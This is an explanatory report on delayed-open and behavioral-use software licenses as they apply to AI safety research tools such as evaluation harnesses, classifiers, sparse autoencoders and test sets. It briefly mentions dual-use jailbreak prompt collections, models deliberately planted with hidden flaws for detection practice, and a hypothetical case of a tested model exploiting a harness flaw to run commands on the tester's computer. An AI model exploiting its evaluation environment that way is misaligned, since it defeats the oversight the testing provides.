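# Delayed-Open and Behavioral-Use Licenses for AI Safety Research Software

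## Software licenses and the tools of AI safety research

Delayed-open and behavioral-use licenses both let owners publish software while keeping some control over how others use it. A delayed-open license lets anyone read the code immediately but withholds some uses, usually commercial ones, until a date the owner sets in advance, when the code becomes open source. A behavioral-use license grants broad rights from the start but permanently forbids a list of uses, such as harassment or making malware. Database and infrastructure companies have been the main users of delayed-open licenses, while behavioral-use licenses developed around AI models.

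AI safety research software means the code, classifiers and test sets that people use to inspect, evaluate or safeguard AI models. Controlling its use matters more than for most research code because some of it is just as useful to attackers. A collection of prompts that draws dangerous answers out of a model helps developers find weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and also helps attackers get past them.

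### Copyright and permission

The copyright in a program usually belongs to whoever wrote it, or to the writer's employer. *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it and distribute copies to the public, and to authorize others to do so. Running a program is not one of these rights. An owner who wants to govern how people use a program must therefore attach terms to the permission to copy it or make a contract.

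Copyright protects the expression in a program but not its algorithms, functions, logic or system design, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Computer Programs*. A laboratory that publishes an evaluation tool on strict terms can therefore use copyright to stop people from copying its code, but not to stop a rival from writing a new program that does the same job. The Office also treats each version with new copyrightable material as a separate work, so an owner can put version 2 under different terms from version 1, and delayed-open licenses make use of this.

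If a researcher uploads the code for a paper and forgets the license file, the code stays under the default copyright rule. *Licensing a repository*, a help page from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, warns that nobody else may then reproduce the code, distribute it or build on it. GitHub's terms let other users do little more than view the repository and "fork" it, which means making a linked copy on the site. If outsiders contribute, Choose License's *No License* points out that each contributor holds the copyright in their own part, and the person who started the project no longer has clear permission to copy the whole.

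A license is permission from the owner, given on certain terms. The leading American case on open source terms, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned free software for programming the chips in model locomotives, published by a volunteer project that Robert Jacobsen ran. The license let anyone copy and modify the files provided that they marked their changes and met certain other terms. A commercial competitor used some of the files in its own product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of what it had changed. The trial court thought this might be a breach of contract but not copyright infringement. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit vacated that ruling. It reasoned that the words "provided that" made the terms conditions on the permission itself, so someone who copies and modifies the files without meeting those conditions does so without permission.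 It added that owners who charge nothing still have economic interests worth protecting, such as their reputation and the improvements that strangers send back.

### Four kinds of license

Permissive licenses impose few conditions. *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause* (Mitchell, 2019) summarizes the MIT, BSD and Apache licenses as "Do what you want with this software." The MIT license mainly requires that the copyright notice and license text stay with the code. A company may build MIT code into a product and keep that product's source code private.

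Copyleft licenses give the same freedom to use and change the program but set conditions on distributing it. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, anyone who distributes a modified version must put the whole of it under the GPL too. This duty normally begins with distribution, so a company that modifies GPL code and keeps it in-house doesn't have to share it. A variant called the Affero GPL also requires an offer of source code to people who use the software over a network. In LWN, a news site that covers Linux, the lawyer Richard Fontana described the GPL as using copyright law to keep software free. Copyleft terms pass from one recipient to the next without the owner's involvement, and behavioral-use licenses pass on a list of forbidden uses in the same way.

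The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open source licenses, dislikes the word "permissive" for the MIT group because it considers every open source license permissive. By its reasoning, an open source license may have conditions, but users must be able to meet them on their own, without registering, paying or asking the owner. Copyleft meets this test because anyone can attach the GPL to their own changes, but a term that requires some users to buy a further license from the owner does not.

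Terms of that last sort are common in source-available licenses, which let people read the code but restrict how they may use it. MariaDB, a database company, publishes its database proxy MaxScale this way. The company's Business Source License (BUSL) is the most used delayed-open license. *The complexity of BUSL transformation* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes it as permitting modification and redistribution but restricting "production use" for a period, generally four years. Proprietary software in the everyday sense, such as Microsoft Windows, gives the public no source code and few rights beyond running the program.

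The Open Source Initiative counts source-available licenses as proprietary. Its board argued this forcefully in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, after the search company Elastic moved its products to source-available terms and kept describing them as open. The board conceded that a company may pick whatever license its business needs, but objected to calling such licenses open source. For safety research, the distinction between source-available and closed software matters in practice, because an outsider who can read an evaluation tool's code can check whether the tool measures what its makers believe it measures, even if the license forbids selling a service built on it.

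### Why open source rules out restrictions on use

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) states that open source means more than access to source code and lists ten criteria that a license must meet. Criterion 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, which means a license must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field. It gives business and genetic research as examples. According to the note on this criterion, the drafters wanted to prevent licenses that shut companies out. The note does not discuss dangerous uses.

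The wording still covers dangerous uses, and the Initiative reads it that way. In its FAQ, the Initiative says a developer cannot stop "evil people" from using a program, because "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." That answer rests on criterion 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups. The same criterion applies to export controls. Some countries restrict the export of certain software, and an open source license may remind users of those laws but may not make compliance a license term, which leaves enforcement to the state.

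The older free software movement reaches the same conclusion from a different philosophy. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out four freedoms, numbered from zero: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. Freedom 0 lets any person or organization use the program for any kind of job, regardless of the developer's purpose and without having to tell the developer. Richard Stallman, who founded the movement, gives a practical reason for this freedom in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. An operating system consists of many components written by different people, who disagree about ethics. If each of them banned the uses they disapproved of, a user would have to check hundreds of licenses before starting any task.

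Stallman would let developers limit uses they dislike only through their choice of what to build. They have no obligation to write features that mainly serve those uses. The GNU Project also considers a program that refuses certain inputs to be free software, because users may remove the refusal and share the result. So the maker of an attack-testing tool can call it open source if they leave out its most dangerous prompts, but not if they include those prompts and forbid their misuse in the license.

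Delayed-open licenses fail these definitions at first, but each version of the software meets them once its open source release date arrives. Until then, a ban on production use keeps a company from running the program in its business, which is the first example of a forbidden restriction under criterion 6. The entry for the *Business Source License 1.1* in SPDX, a standard catalogue of license texts, notes that the license "is not an Open Source license" and that the work will eventually come under one. *Delayed Open Source Publication*, a survey by Schoen, Vasile and Fogel for the Open Source Initiative, likewise defines the practice as release under a proprietary license followed by a planned open source release.

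With behavioral-use licenses the conflict is permanent, because their purpose is to restrict use. Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind the RAIL family, says its licenses let developers restrict the use of their AI technology to prevent harmful applications. The Free Software Foundation called such licenses nonfree and unethical in an April 2026 statement, which Slashdot quoted in *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Part of its complaint is that the licenses do not require anyone to release training data, training settings or source code, so a developer can use them and still leave users with little control over the system. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a panel on the same subject, includes a suggestion that models with use restrictions should carry another name,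 such as "responsible source."

Whether a license meets the Open Source Definition is a separate question from whether its restrictions prevent harm.

### What the Open Source AI Definition adds

The Open Source Definition requires source code in the form programmers would prefer for making changes. A trained model has no obvious equivalent. Its behavior comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training that nobody can read like code or edit by hand with much success. The Open Source Initiative wrote a separate definition for AI to deal with this, and InfoQ (2024) reported its approval in November of that year.

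Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition lists what a developer has to provide:

- Information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. The developer has to describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, but does not have to publish all of it.
- The complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under approved open source licenses.
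- The parameters, such as the weights, under terms that the Initiative approves.

The new definition keeps the old rule on use. Anyone may use the system, or a single part of it such as the weights, for any purpose without asking permission. Copyleft conditions remain acceptable. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative remarked that it did not need the new definition to assess the licenses of Meta's Llama 3 models, since they already failed freedom 0 and criteria 5 and 6 of the old one.

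The main addition in the Open Source AI Definition is a disclosure requirement. If a company releases a safety classifier with its weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license but discloses nothing about the training data, the classifier is not Open Source AI, even though anyone may use it for any purpose. The definition also does not specify a legal mechanism for making weights free. They "may be free by their nature" or may need a license, because the law has not settled whether copyright protects them.

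### The tools and their parts

Interpretability libraries let researchers look inside a model while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. A library such as TransformerLens lets a researcher record and change the activations at any layer. In one common experiment, the researcher runs two prompts that differ in a single fact, copies the activations at one point from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, that point carries information about the fact.

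An evaluation harness sends tasks to a model, scores the answers and keeps a log, so that two teams can run the same test and compare results. Inspect, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a widely used example. For models that act as agents, a harness also supplies the tools the model may use and an isolated computer to keep it from doing damage.

Safety classifiers are models, usually small ones. Meta's Llama Guard labels a user's request or another model's reply as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazard categories. Researchers use classifiers to grade test results, and companies use them as filters in live products. Filtering a live product is production use, so a license that doesn't permit production use restricts a classifier much more than a library that people mostly run in experiments.

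Sparse autoencoders are interpretability tools, but they consist of trained weights. A model's activations are hard to interpret because each number in them usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of "features." Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activations and penalizes using many features at once. Ideally, each feature then matches something a person can name, such as a programming language or a tone of flattery. Training these networks for a large model takes a lot of computing, so people share the finished weights, as Google DeepMind did with its Gemma Scope collection. Other trained artifacts include probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations, and models in which researchers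 have deliberately planted a hidden flaw to practice finding it.

Test sets are data, made up of questions, prompts or tasks, often with answers or scoring rules. HarmBench, for instance, collects requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. An owner might want a license to forbid misuse of a test set because its contents may be harmful in themselves. The owner might also want to forbid training on the data, since a model can score well just because the questions leaked into its training data.

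Many of these tools combine code, weights and data, each of which can carry its own license. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a chapter in a handbook for researchers, makes the same point about AI systems in general. Some models carry ordinary software licenses such as MIT or Apache 2.0, others have licenses written for one model or company, and the accompanying data and source code may have different terms. Licensing can be especially complicated for a sparse autoencoder. Its training code might be under MIT and its weights under a Creative Commons license, while the language model that supplied the activations has its developer's own use restrictions. Someone who downloads only the weights may never see the other two sets of terms.

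The owner of such a tool has several things to license and may have more than one reason to restrict them, such as keeping the tool from people who would use it to strip a model's safeguards or making competitors pay. In either case, can the owner use a license to control who uses these tools, and for what?

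## How delayed-open licenses work

A delayed-open license gives users limited permissions from the day of release and an ordinary open source license later. Owners differ in how long they make users wait, what ends the wait, and which uses they restrict until then.

### Dates, events and conditions

In their 2024 survey for the Open Source Initiative, Schoen and colleagues sorted the practice into three types. In scheduled relicensing, the software becomes open source after a period the owner fixes in advance. In event-driven relicensing, the owner opens a version when an expected event occurs, typically the publication of the next proprietary version. In conditional relicensing, the owner promises to open the code if a less certain condition is met, such as a funding target. For example, the makers of SLYR, a tool for converting map files, promised to open each component six months after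 sponsors pledged enough money for it. Schedules are now much more common than event triggers, and Schoen and colleagues warn that promises to open code don't always lead to a release.

The oldest notable case in the survey is Ghostscript, a program that turns page-description files into images for screens and printers. Around 1998 its author, L. Peter Deutsch, was releasing new versions under the Aladdin Free Public License, which did not permit commercial redistribution, and then releasing them under the GPL about a year later. It bothered Deutsch that fax software vendors shipped Ghostscript with their products and paid nothing. The GPL allowed this because their software launched Ghostscript as a separate program. With the delay, a vendor had to pay for the current version or ship an old one.

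Ghostscript's owners dropped the delay in 2006 and began offering the same version under both the GPL and a paid license. They had concluded that their customers, mostly companies building the software into devices, were paying to avoid the GPL's requirement to share source code. The one-year wait for the free version had little effect on those customers' decision to pay. Deutsch, who had sold the business by then, recalled that the delay complicated things and did not increase revenue.

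Copyleft would be a harder way to earn money from AI safety tools, because the GPL imposes no obligation that a company would pay to avoid if it only runs an evaluation harness in-house. MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same argument for BUSL in general, stating that selling exceptions to the GPL works only for software that other companies want to embed deeply in their own products.

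The developers of the KDE desktop built it on Qt, a toolkit for making windows and menus, and worried about depending on a single company, Qt's developer Trolltech. Trolltech agreed that a KDE foundation could release Qt under a permissive license if the company substantially stopped developing it for more than a year. Later contracts required Qt's owners to publish open source versions within 12 months of any proprietary release. According to Schoen and colleagues, the owners generally did more than they had to, and neither safeguard was ever needed. A research group that builds its experiments on a startup's interpretability library could reasonably ask for a similar promise.

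Ghostscript's schedule was a public pledge, and somebody had to publish each old version under the GPL by hand. Newer licenses put the date in the license text, so the license changes even if the company has closed or lost interest. That has not satisfied every critic. The free software advocate Bradley Kuhn called the Ghostscript approach "manipulative marketing" on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, in an exchange that Jagielski (2023) continued in *Query on "delayed open source" licensing*.

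### The Business Source License

MariaDB wrote BUSL in 2016 and published the current version, 1.1, in 2017. The software's owner fills in a few blanks in the license and may not change anything else.

The BUSL text in SPDX lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and make "non-production use" of the work from the day of release, but it does not define production. MariaDB tells its customers that they need no subscription for test and development environments. According to its guide for other companies, *Adopting and Developing BSL Software*, production use typically means the software is delivering significant value to a business. Anyone whose use goes beyond what the license permits must buy a commercial license or stop using the software. A user who breaks the terms with one version loses their BUSL rights to all versions.

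The additional use grant is the blank in which an owner can permit some production use or write "None". ArcticDB, a database, allows every use except a commercial service in which outside customers create their own tables. Several other projects have similar grants, so companies can run the software in their business as long as they don't sell it as a hosted service. The owner of a safety classifier could likewise let any company filter its own chatbot for free but charge companies that sell filtering to others.

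Under the license, a version becomes open source on the change date, which the owner picks, or on the fourth anniversary of that version's first public release, whichever comes first. Of the sixteen well-known BUSL projects that Schoen and colleagues tabulated, eight had a four-year delay, four had three years and one had two. Two others counted in calendar years. DragonflyDB listed five years, but the fifth year has no effect under version 1.1 because of the four-year limit.

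The change license is the open source license that then takes effect. It must be the GPL, version 2 or later, or a license that allows code under it to be included in a GPL program. The owner may add other change licenses, but at least one must meet this requirement. Fourteen of the sixteen projects chose Apache 2.0.

Until the change date, BUSL terms also cover modified copies. A researcher who improves a BUSL tool may share the result, but MariaDB explains that they may not put it under the MIT license. An open source project also can't copy BUSL code into its own code. These restrictions would be a nuisance in a field where people routinely build one library on top of another. The owner may offer narrower terms for future versions, but earlier versions keep their original terms.

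BUSL can also cover more than code. In version 1.1 of the license, MariaDB replaced "Software" with "Licensed Work" so that owners could use it for other kinds of work. A laboratory could therefore try it on a test set or the weights of a sparse autoencoder, though it is unsettled whether copyright applies to weights at all.

### The two-year licenses

Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software and helped fund the Open Source Initiative's survey, used BUSL from 2019 and then wrote a replacement, the Functional Source License, released in November 2023. The license's website, Fair Source's *FSL*, argues that BUSL's additional use grants vary so much that each project effectively has its own license, and that four years is too long a delay.

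The Functional Source License has a fixed delay of two years and ends in either Apache 2.0 or MIT. The grant of the later license is irrevocable and comes with the software on the first day. Until it takes effect, according to the text in SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License*, people may use the software for any purpose except a "Competing Use". That means making the software available to others in a commercial product or service of one of these kinds:

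- It substitutes for the software.
- It substitutes for another product that the owner already offered, using the software, when it released that version.
- It offers the same or substantially similar functionality.

The license expressly allows internal use and non-commercial research. An AI company could run an evaluation tool on its live products from the first day, which BUSL without an additional use grant would not allow. The license also permits professional services for clients who comply with its terms, so a consultant could help them set up the tool and interpret its results. An auditor who runs the tool privately and hands over only a report probably isn't making the software available to anyone, although the text doesn't address that case. A website where customers pay to run the tool on their models would be a competing use if the software's owner sells the same service, and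 probably even if the owner doesn't, since the site offers the same functionality as the tool.

Keygen, which sells software for managing license keys, derived the Fair Core License from the Functional Source License. The version Keygen uses for its own product keeps the competition clause and the two-year delay before Apache 2.0, and another version converts to MIT instead. The Fair Core License also bans disabling or getting around license keys, so an owner can publish all the code but reserve some features for people who hold a key.

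For a safety tool, the key might protect the most dangerous set of test prompts. This protection would be weak, because anyone who can edit the published source can remove the key check, and the license only makes removing it unlawful. If the prompts are stored unencrypted in the repository, people can read them without removing the check.

Companies also choose these licenses to reassure customers. Under Keygen's earlier source-available license, which had no end date, customers could have lost lawful use of paid features if the company failed. Sentry's Chad Whitacre similarly writes in *Now's The Time For Delayed Open Source* (2024) that Sentry's products could survive if anything happened to the company. He also says the delay keeps much larger competitors from profiting from Sentry's work.

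### An evaluation tool in three versions

Suppose a company publishes an evaluation tool under BUSL with the usual four-year delay, Apache 2.0 as the change license and no additional use grant. Version 1.0 comes out on March 1, 2027. The company discovers that a model under test can use a flaw in the tool to run commands on the tester's computer. It fixes the flaw in version 1.1, released on June 1, 2028. Version 2.0, with new features, follows on March 1, 2029. If the company gives each release its own change date, 1.0 becomes open source on March 1, 2031, 1.1 on June 1, 2032, and 2.0 on March 1, 2033.

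The table lists the versions that four users could run on three days without buying a license.

| User and purpose | July 1, 2027 | April 1, 2031 | April 1, 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University running experiments for a paper | 1.0 | All three | All three |
| Safety nonprofit comparing models for a one-off report | 1.0 | All three | All three |
| AI company scoring replies in a live product | None | 1.0 only | All three |
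| Commercial auditor testing clients' models for a fee | None | 1.0 only | All three |

BUSL has no exemption for universities or nonprofits, so the university's and the nonprofit's rights depend on how they use the tool. If the university used it to check replies from a chatbot that advises its students, it would need a commercial license. The nonprofit might need one too if it turned its report into a permanent rating service.

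BUSL's limit on production use is harder to apply to an AI company that runs the tool on a model before release. A test database is fairly easy to tell from the live one that customers depend on. An evaluation tool only runs tests, so its ordinary use looks like non-production use. But if the company won't release a model until it passes, the tool is also part of the company's regular operations. A cautious lawyer would ask the owner for written permission. Someone who puts a safety tool under BUSL would do well to state in the additional use grant whether this use is allowed.

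On April 1, 2031, the auditor can use version 1.0 for free, but that version still has the flaw. The repaired version, 1.1, stays restricted for another 14 months because its four years began when it was released. Until then, the auditor can pay for 1.1 or write an independent repair for 1.0, but cannot copy the company's repair into 1.0.

Owners can avoid this. MariaDB counts a release as a new version only if it adds features, so a bug fix keeps the existing change date. But under the Functional Source License, Fair Source applies the two years to every version made available, including each change that a developer uploads to a public code repository, so each security fix has its own two-year wait. Materialize, a database company that uses BUSL, gets a similar effect with a program that resets the change date every day to four years ahead. Schoen and colleagues found that most projects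 had no clear system for updating their dates, and for some it was hard to tell which versions the license covered.

Users may therefore need help finding out which versions have converted to an open-source license. The volunteer tracker captnemo.in checks projects on GitHub daily and lists, for each project, the newest version whose conversion date has passed.

### Two years, four years and the pace of AI

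The delays came from companies selling databases and web services, and a four-year-old version of that software may still be useful. AI models change much faster. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks models can complete, and cited an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

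Delays of two and four years are eight and sixteen times Raschka's figure. By the time a new evaluation tool reaches its change date under BUSL, open-weight models will probably have overtaken the closed models it was built to test, many times over if the present pace holds. A tool released under a four-year delay in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, would become open source only in December 2026.

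The comparison shows how quickly the models under study are replaced, but it doesn't measure how long research code stays useful. An evaluation harness can work with later models as long as someone maintains the code that connects it to them. A sparse autoencoder fits one model's activations, so it is of little direct use on that model's successor, though researchers may keep studying the old model for years. Test questions can lose their value within months if models learn to answer nearly all of them. If a package contains all of these, a single delay would be too long for some parts and might hardly matter for others.

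The lag also measures how fast rival developers catch up using their own data and computing power, without waiting for anyone's change date. A rival can likewise write a new evaluation tool from scratch, so a long delay may encourage duplicate work without giving the owner much of a lead.

Schoen and colleagues saw some evidence that delayed release works best for cutting-edge software whose newest features are worth paying for. If last year's version is good enough for most users, they can wait for the free one, as Ghostscript's users could. A fast-moving field therefore helps an owner who wants revenue, but it also makes the eventual open source version less valuable to everybody else. Schoen and colleagues suspected that the benefits of open source shrink as the delay grows, although they did not measure this. MariaDB recommends a four-year delay for most software but suggests a shorter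 one for rapidly developing software, to encourage outside contributions. This reasoning suggests a delay of months for most AI safety tools.

### Grok and the promise to open older models

Some AI developers have tried a looser form of delayed release, publishing an older model's weights once a newer model has replaced it. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes xAI's pattern of opening each previous generation after the newer one stabilizes.

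For its first open release, in March 2024, xAI published the weights and code of Grok-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Willison noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that xAI revealed very little about the training data.

Grok 2 followed in August 2025, when xAI made the weights available for anyone to download and Musk announced that the company's best model of 2024 was now open source. But the license, as xAI (2025) updated it that November, is revocable, requires commercial users to follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and forbids using the model to train other general-purpose AI models. These terms fail the Open Source Definition, and they include no date on which the restrictions end.

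Musk promised at the same time to open Grok 3 in about six months (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). When asked again in February 2026, just as the six months were running out, he answered "Yes". In July, It's FOSS reported in *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) that the deadline had passed with no release, and by late 2026 the only Grok weights available were still those of Grok-1 and Grok 2.

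The company kept some of its other promises. In January 2026 it published the code that ranks posts on the social network X, and it updated the code in May as promised. An earlier version from 2023 never got its promised update. In July the company also released Grok Build, a coding tool, under Apache 2.0, a day after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their private files to the company's servers (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). Grok Build is software that connects to a model, so its release did nothing to fulfill the promise about Grok 3.

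Under BUSL, users already have the code when the change date comes and their rights expand automatically, so a company can't break its promise by doing nothing. The public has no copy of Grok 3's weights, so even a binding license with a change date would be useless until xAI uploaded them. A laboratory could make a promise of later release more credible by giving the weights to an independent custodian to publish on a set date. Otherwise, researchers who plan a study around the promised model are relying on the company's goodwill.

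### What these licenses leave unrestricted

Delayed-open licenses protect an owner's business. If someone uses an attack-testing tool at home to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot, the Functional Source License permits it because that person isn't competing with the tool's owner. BUSL probably permits it too, as non-production use. A criminal group that ran the tool every day as part of a fraud business would break BUSL's terms, but only in the same way as an honest auditor who hadn't paid for a license.

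An owner can add only a limited safety rule through the additional use grant. For instance, the owner could allow production use to everyone except people who use the tool for fraud. But the grant can only add permissions, so those people would keep their right to non-production use, and much misuse would begin in private experiments. The rule would also end on the change date.

On the date a version becomes open source, every user gets the same rights to it, including the users the owner most wanted to keep out. The owner can't then switch to a license that forbids certain uses, because BUSL requires the change license to be compatible with the GPL, which doesn't allow added restrictions on use. If the tool proves more dangerous than expected in its third year, the owner can stop releasing new versions or put them under stricter terms, but the versions already published will still become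 open source on schedule.

Under a delayed-open license, anyone can read the code from the first day, and only the permission for some commercial uses comes later. The license therefore doesn't provide a period of secrecy like the one security researchers often give a manufacturer to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An owner who fears what attackers could learn from a tool has to keep the sensitive parts unpublished, as some evaluators do with their test questions.

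## How behavioral-use licenses work

In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, published code for handling it under the MIT license with one added line, which appears in SPDX's *JSON License*: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford later told an audience at Yahoo that the war on terror had just started and he felt he should do his part against the evildoers. The line is a complete behavioral-use restriction, and people were still arguing about it in 2019.

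The complaints came from organizations that redistribute other people's software. Callaway (2009) reported in *Review Request* that Red Hat's lawyers had identified the JSON code as the key problem in a web server package. In 2012 a developer at Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, filed bugs against every package that contained the line. Antunes (2012) pointed out in *RFC on MBF* that most of the packages had copied code from one owner, so persuading one person might be enough. But a colleague had tried two years earlier and failed, and another developer replied that Crockford seemed to enjoy being asked. Izdebski (2019) told a packager who had come across the license that Fedora, another version of Linux, bans it as non-free. The Apache Software Foundation also decided against the license in 2016. In *Apache and the JSON license*, a reader comment on LWN, gwolf (2016) welcomed the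 decision but predicted that many projects would keep the code anyway.

Black Duck, which checks software for licensing problems, noted that the license defines "Software" but not "Good" or "Evil". Licensing lawyer Heather Meeker (2019, *Good and not Evil*) wrote that clients had asked her for years what to do about the line. Crockford made exceptions for some who asked. When IBM's lawyers wanted separate terms for JSLint, his tool for checking code, he gave the company, its customers and its "minions" permission to use it for evil. He also released one version of his JSON library under Apache 2.0 in 2006 so that an Apache project could include it, according to Bourg (2014, *libjson-java contains non free elements from json.org*).

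No one in these disputes was accused of doing evil. Careful organizations spent time and paid legal fees because of the line, while a malicious user could ignore it.

### From a short list to Stable Diffusion

The founders of RAIL replaced "evil" with a list of specific uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues date the proposal to 2018, and the initiative started in 2019. VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* describes a group that included researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM, who had met through an academy for young computer scientists. After most of a year of discussions, the patent lawyer Christopher Hines, who expected "several legal challenges", wrote their first two licenses, one for end users and one for source code.

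The first list of use restrictions covered surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and criminal justice. In its *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative asked whose definition of "responsible" applied, and answered that developers should keep some leverage over how others use their code. In practice, this means each code owner decides what counts as responsible.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, June 2022) is the fullest statement of the idea. It argues that ethical guidelines for AI are not enforced and legislation is slow, whereas a developer can attach an enforceable license immediately. It supports this argument with two case studies.

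One example turns four statements from the Montreal Declaration, a set of AI ethics principles, into license terms. One of the statements is that nobody should develop AI systems to spread lies or propaganda. The matching term forbids that use. It also requires licensees who discover that the technology is accidentally spreading such material to take countermeasures, including assigning people to the problem.

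In the second case study, Contractor and colleagues used IBM's FactSheets, which describe what a model does well and badly, to write restrictions for five models based on their known weaknesses. An image captioning model might describe a scene wrongly, so its clause bans using the model to identify things for visually impaired people. A weather model was trained only on data about the northeastern United States, so its clause bans using it to forecast weather anywhere else.

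Contractor and colleagues used the case studies to show that people could write such clauses, and stressed that they weren't necessarily arguing for these ones. The case studies succeed at that, but the weather clause could also block useful research. A meteorologist who ran the model on Texas to measure its errors would arguably break the license, though a warning in the documentation would have protected the public just as well. A safety classifier trained on English prompts could carry a similar ban on other languages, which would first inconvenience researchers checking how badly it performs in them.

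BLOOM, a major language model covering 46 languages, followed within weeks. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, released it on July 12, 2022. Responsible AI Licenses counts BLOOM's license as an OpenRAIL, the freely reusable kind, and BigScience soon turned it into a general version for any model. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who helped create these licenses, wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that developers worried about misuse previously had almost no alternative to closing access.

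Stable Diffusion, an image generator that became popular that summer, used an adapted version called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. According to the RAIL Initiative, the adaptation removed the restrictions on publishing generated content without labeling it as machine-made and on impersonating people without their consent, for example with deepfakes. Both are likely misuses of an image generator, so users can't infer from the name OpenRAIL which uses a particular license forbids.

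### What the names mean

Some developers were releasing models for research only, with lists of forbidden uses. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, these licenses prompted a naming scheme. A license counts as a RAIL if it restricts users' behavior and requires later users to accept at least the same restrictions. "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may license it onward on any terms, including commercial ones, that keep the restrictions. A ResearchRAIL allows only research. A plain RAIL can be an ordinary proprietary license that charges a fee or forbids redistribution.

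The letters at the end of a RAIL license's name identify the material it restricts. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* uses D for data, A for an application or online service, M for a model and S for source code. For example, a RAIL-D would cover a test set, a RAIL-M would cover a sparse autoencoder's weights and a RAIL-S would cover an interpretability library. An owner can cover several kinds of material by combining the letters, up to RAIL-DAMS, which covers all four.

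The letters at the end of a RAIL license's name, such as the M for "model" in OpenRAIL-M, show what the license covers, and anything else has its own terms. BLOOM's use restrictions cover the model but not its source code. BigCode, a BigScience offshoot that builds code-writing models, likewise licensed its source code separately, under Apache 2.0 (BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*). Someone who takes only the evaluation scripts published with such a model can use them for any purpose.

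### One license, clause by clause

The general BigScience license of August 2022 is a good one to read closely because many later licenses copy it. Its text is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of license texts, as *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* (2022).

**Grant.** Paragraph 2 gives everyone a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to copy, adapt and distribute the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code. Paragraph 3 adds a patent license. These grants resemble those in Apache 2.0, except that the rights in the model are subject to further conditions on use.

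Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in Attachment A, which has thirteen items. Some apply only to acts done for a certain purpose, such as generating false information "with the purpose of harming others". Others cover whole activities, such as giving medical advice or making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. The first item forbids any use that breaks an applicable law.

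Paragraph 4(a) of BLOOM's license requires anyone who distributes the model to include the restrictions in their own agreement as "an enforceable provision" and to notify the next user. Hosting the model as an online service counts as distribution. The duty also covers derivatives, including a new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to imitate it. If that definition is legally valid, a company can't avoid the restrictions by training a copy. The accompanying code is exempt.

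**Outputs.** The licensor claims no rights in the output users generate. But paragraph 6 makes users accountable for that output "and its subsequent uses", and nobody may use it in a way that violates the license.

**Updates.** Under paragraph 7, the licensor may restrict misuse remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Remote restriction has little effect on weights that someone has already downloaded to a disconnected computer. The duty to update also makes experiments harder to reproduce, because researchers need the version that the first team used. BigScience intended the clause for critical failures of a model, but users feared having to adopt every new version, even a worse one. A successor, ScanCode LicenseDB's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dropped the duty that November.

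The license has no general termination clause. Its patent grant ends if the user brings a patent suit over the model, but its copyright grant is irrevocable. The text does not make clear whether someone who once uses the model for harassment loses all rights to it or only lacks permission for that use.

Version 1.1 of RAIL's source code license, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022), lets the owner respond to a forbidden use by ending the license, demanding the return or destruction of all copies, and even disabling the software with instructions built into it. The owner may also post a notice for a year that the license "was violated by the Licensor". The licensor is the owner, so the drafters presumably meant the licensee. The sample license that Contractor and colleagues published five months earlier contains the same slip.

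### A library passes through three hands

Suppose a university publishes an interpretability library under version 1.1 of the source code license. A start-up adds a dashboard and a probe that detects when the text a language model is reading looks dishonest, then sells the package to an insurer. The insurer feeds claim letters to the model, scores each letter for fraud and refuses the claims with the highest scores. Section 3.2 of the license forbids using the software to deny a claim because of a predicted likelihood of fraud.

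For the ban to reach the insurer, the first two parties have to pass it on:

1. The university publishes the library with the license attached. The list of forbidden uses doesn't bind the university for the code it owns.
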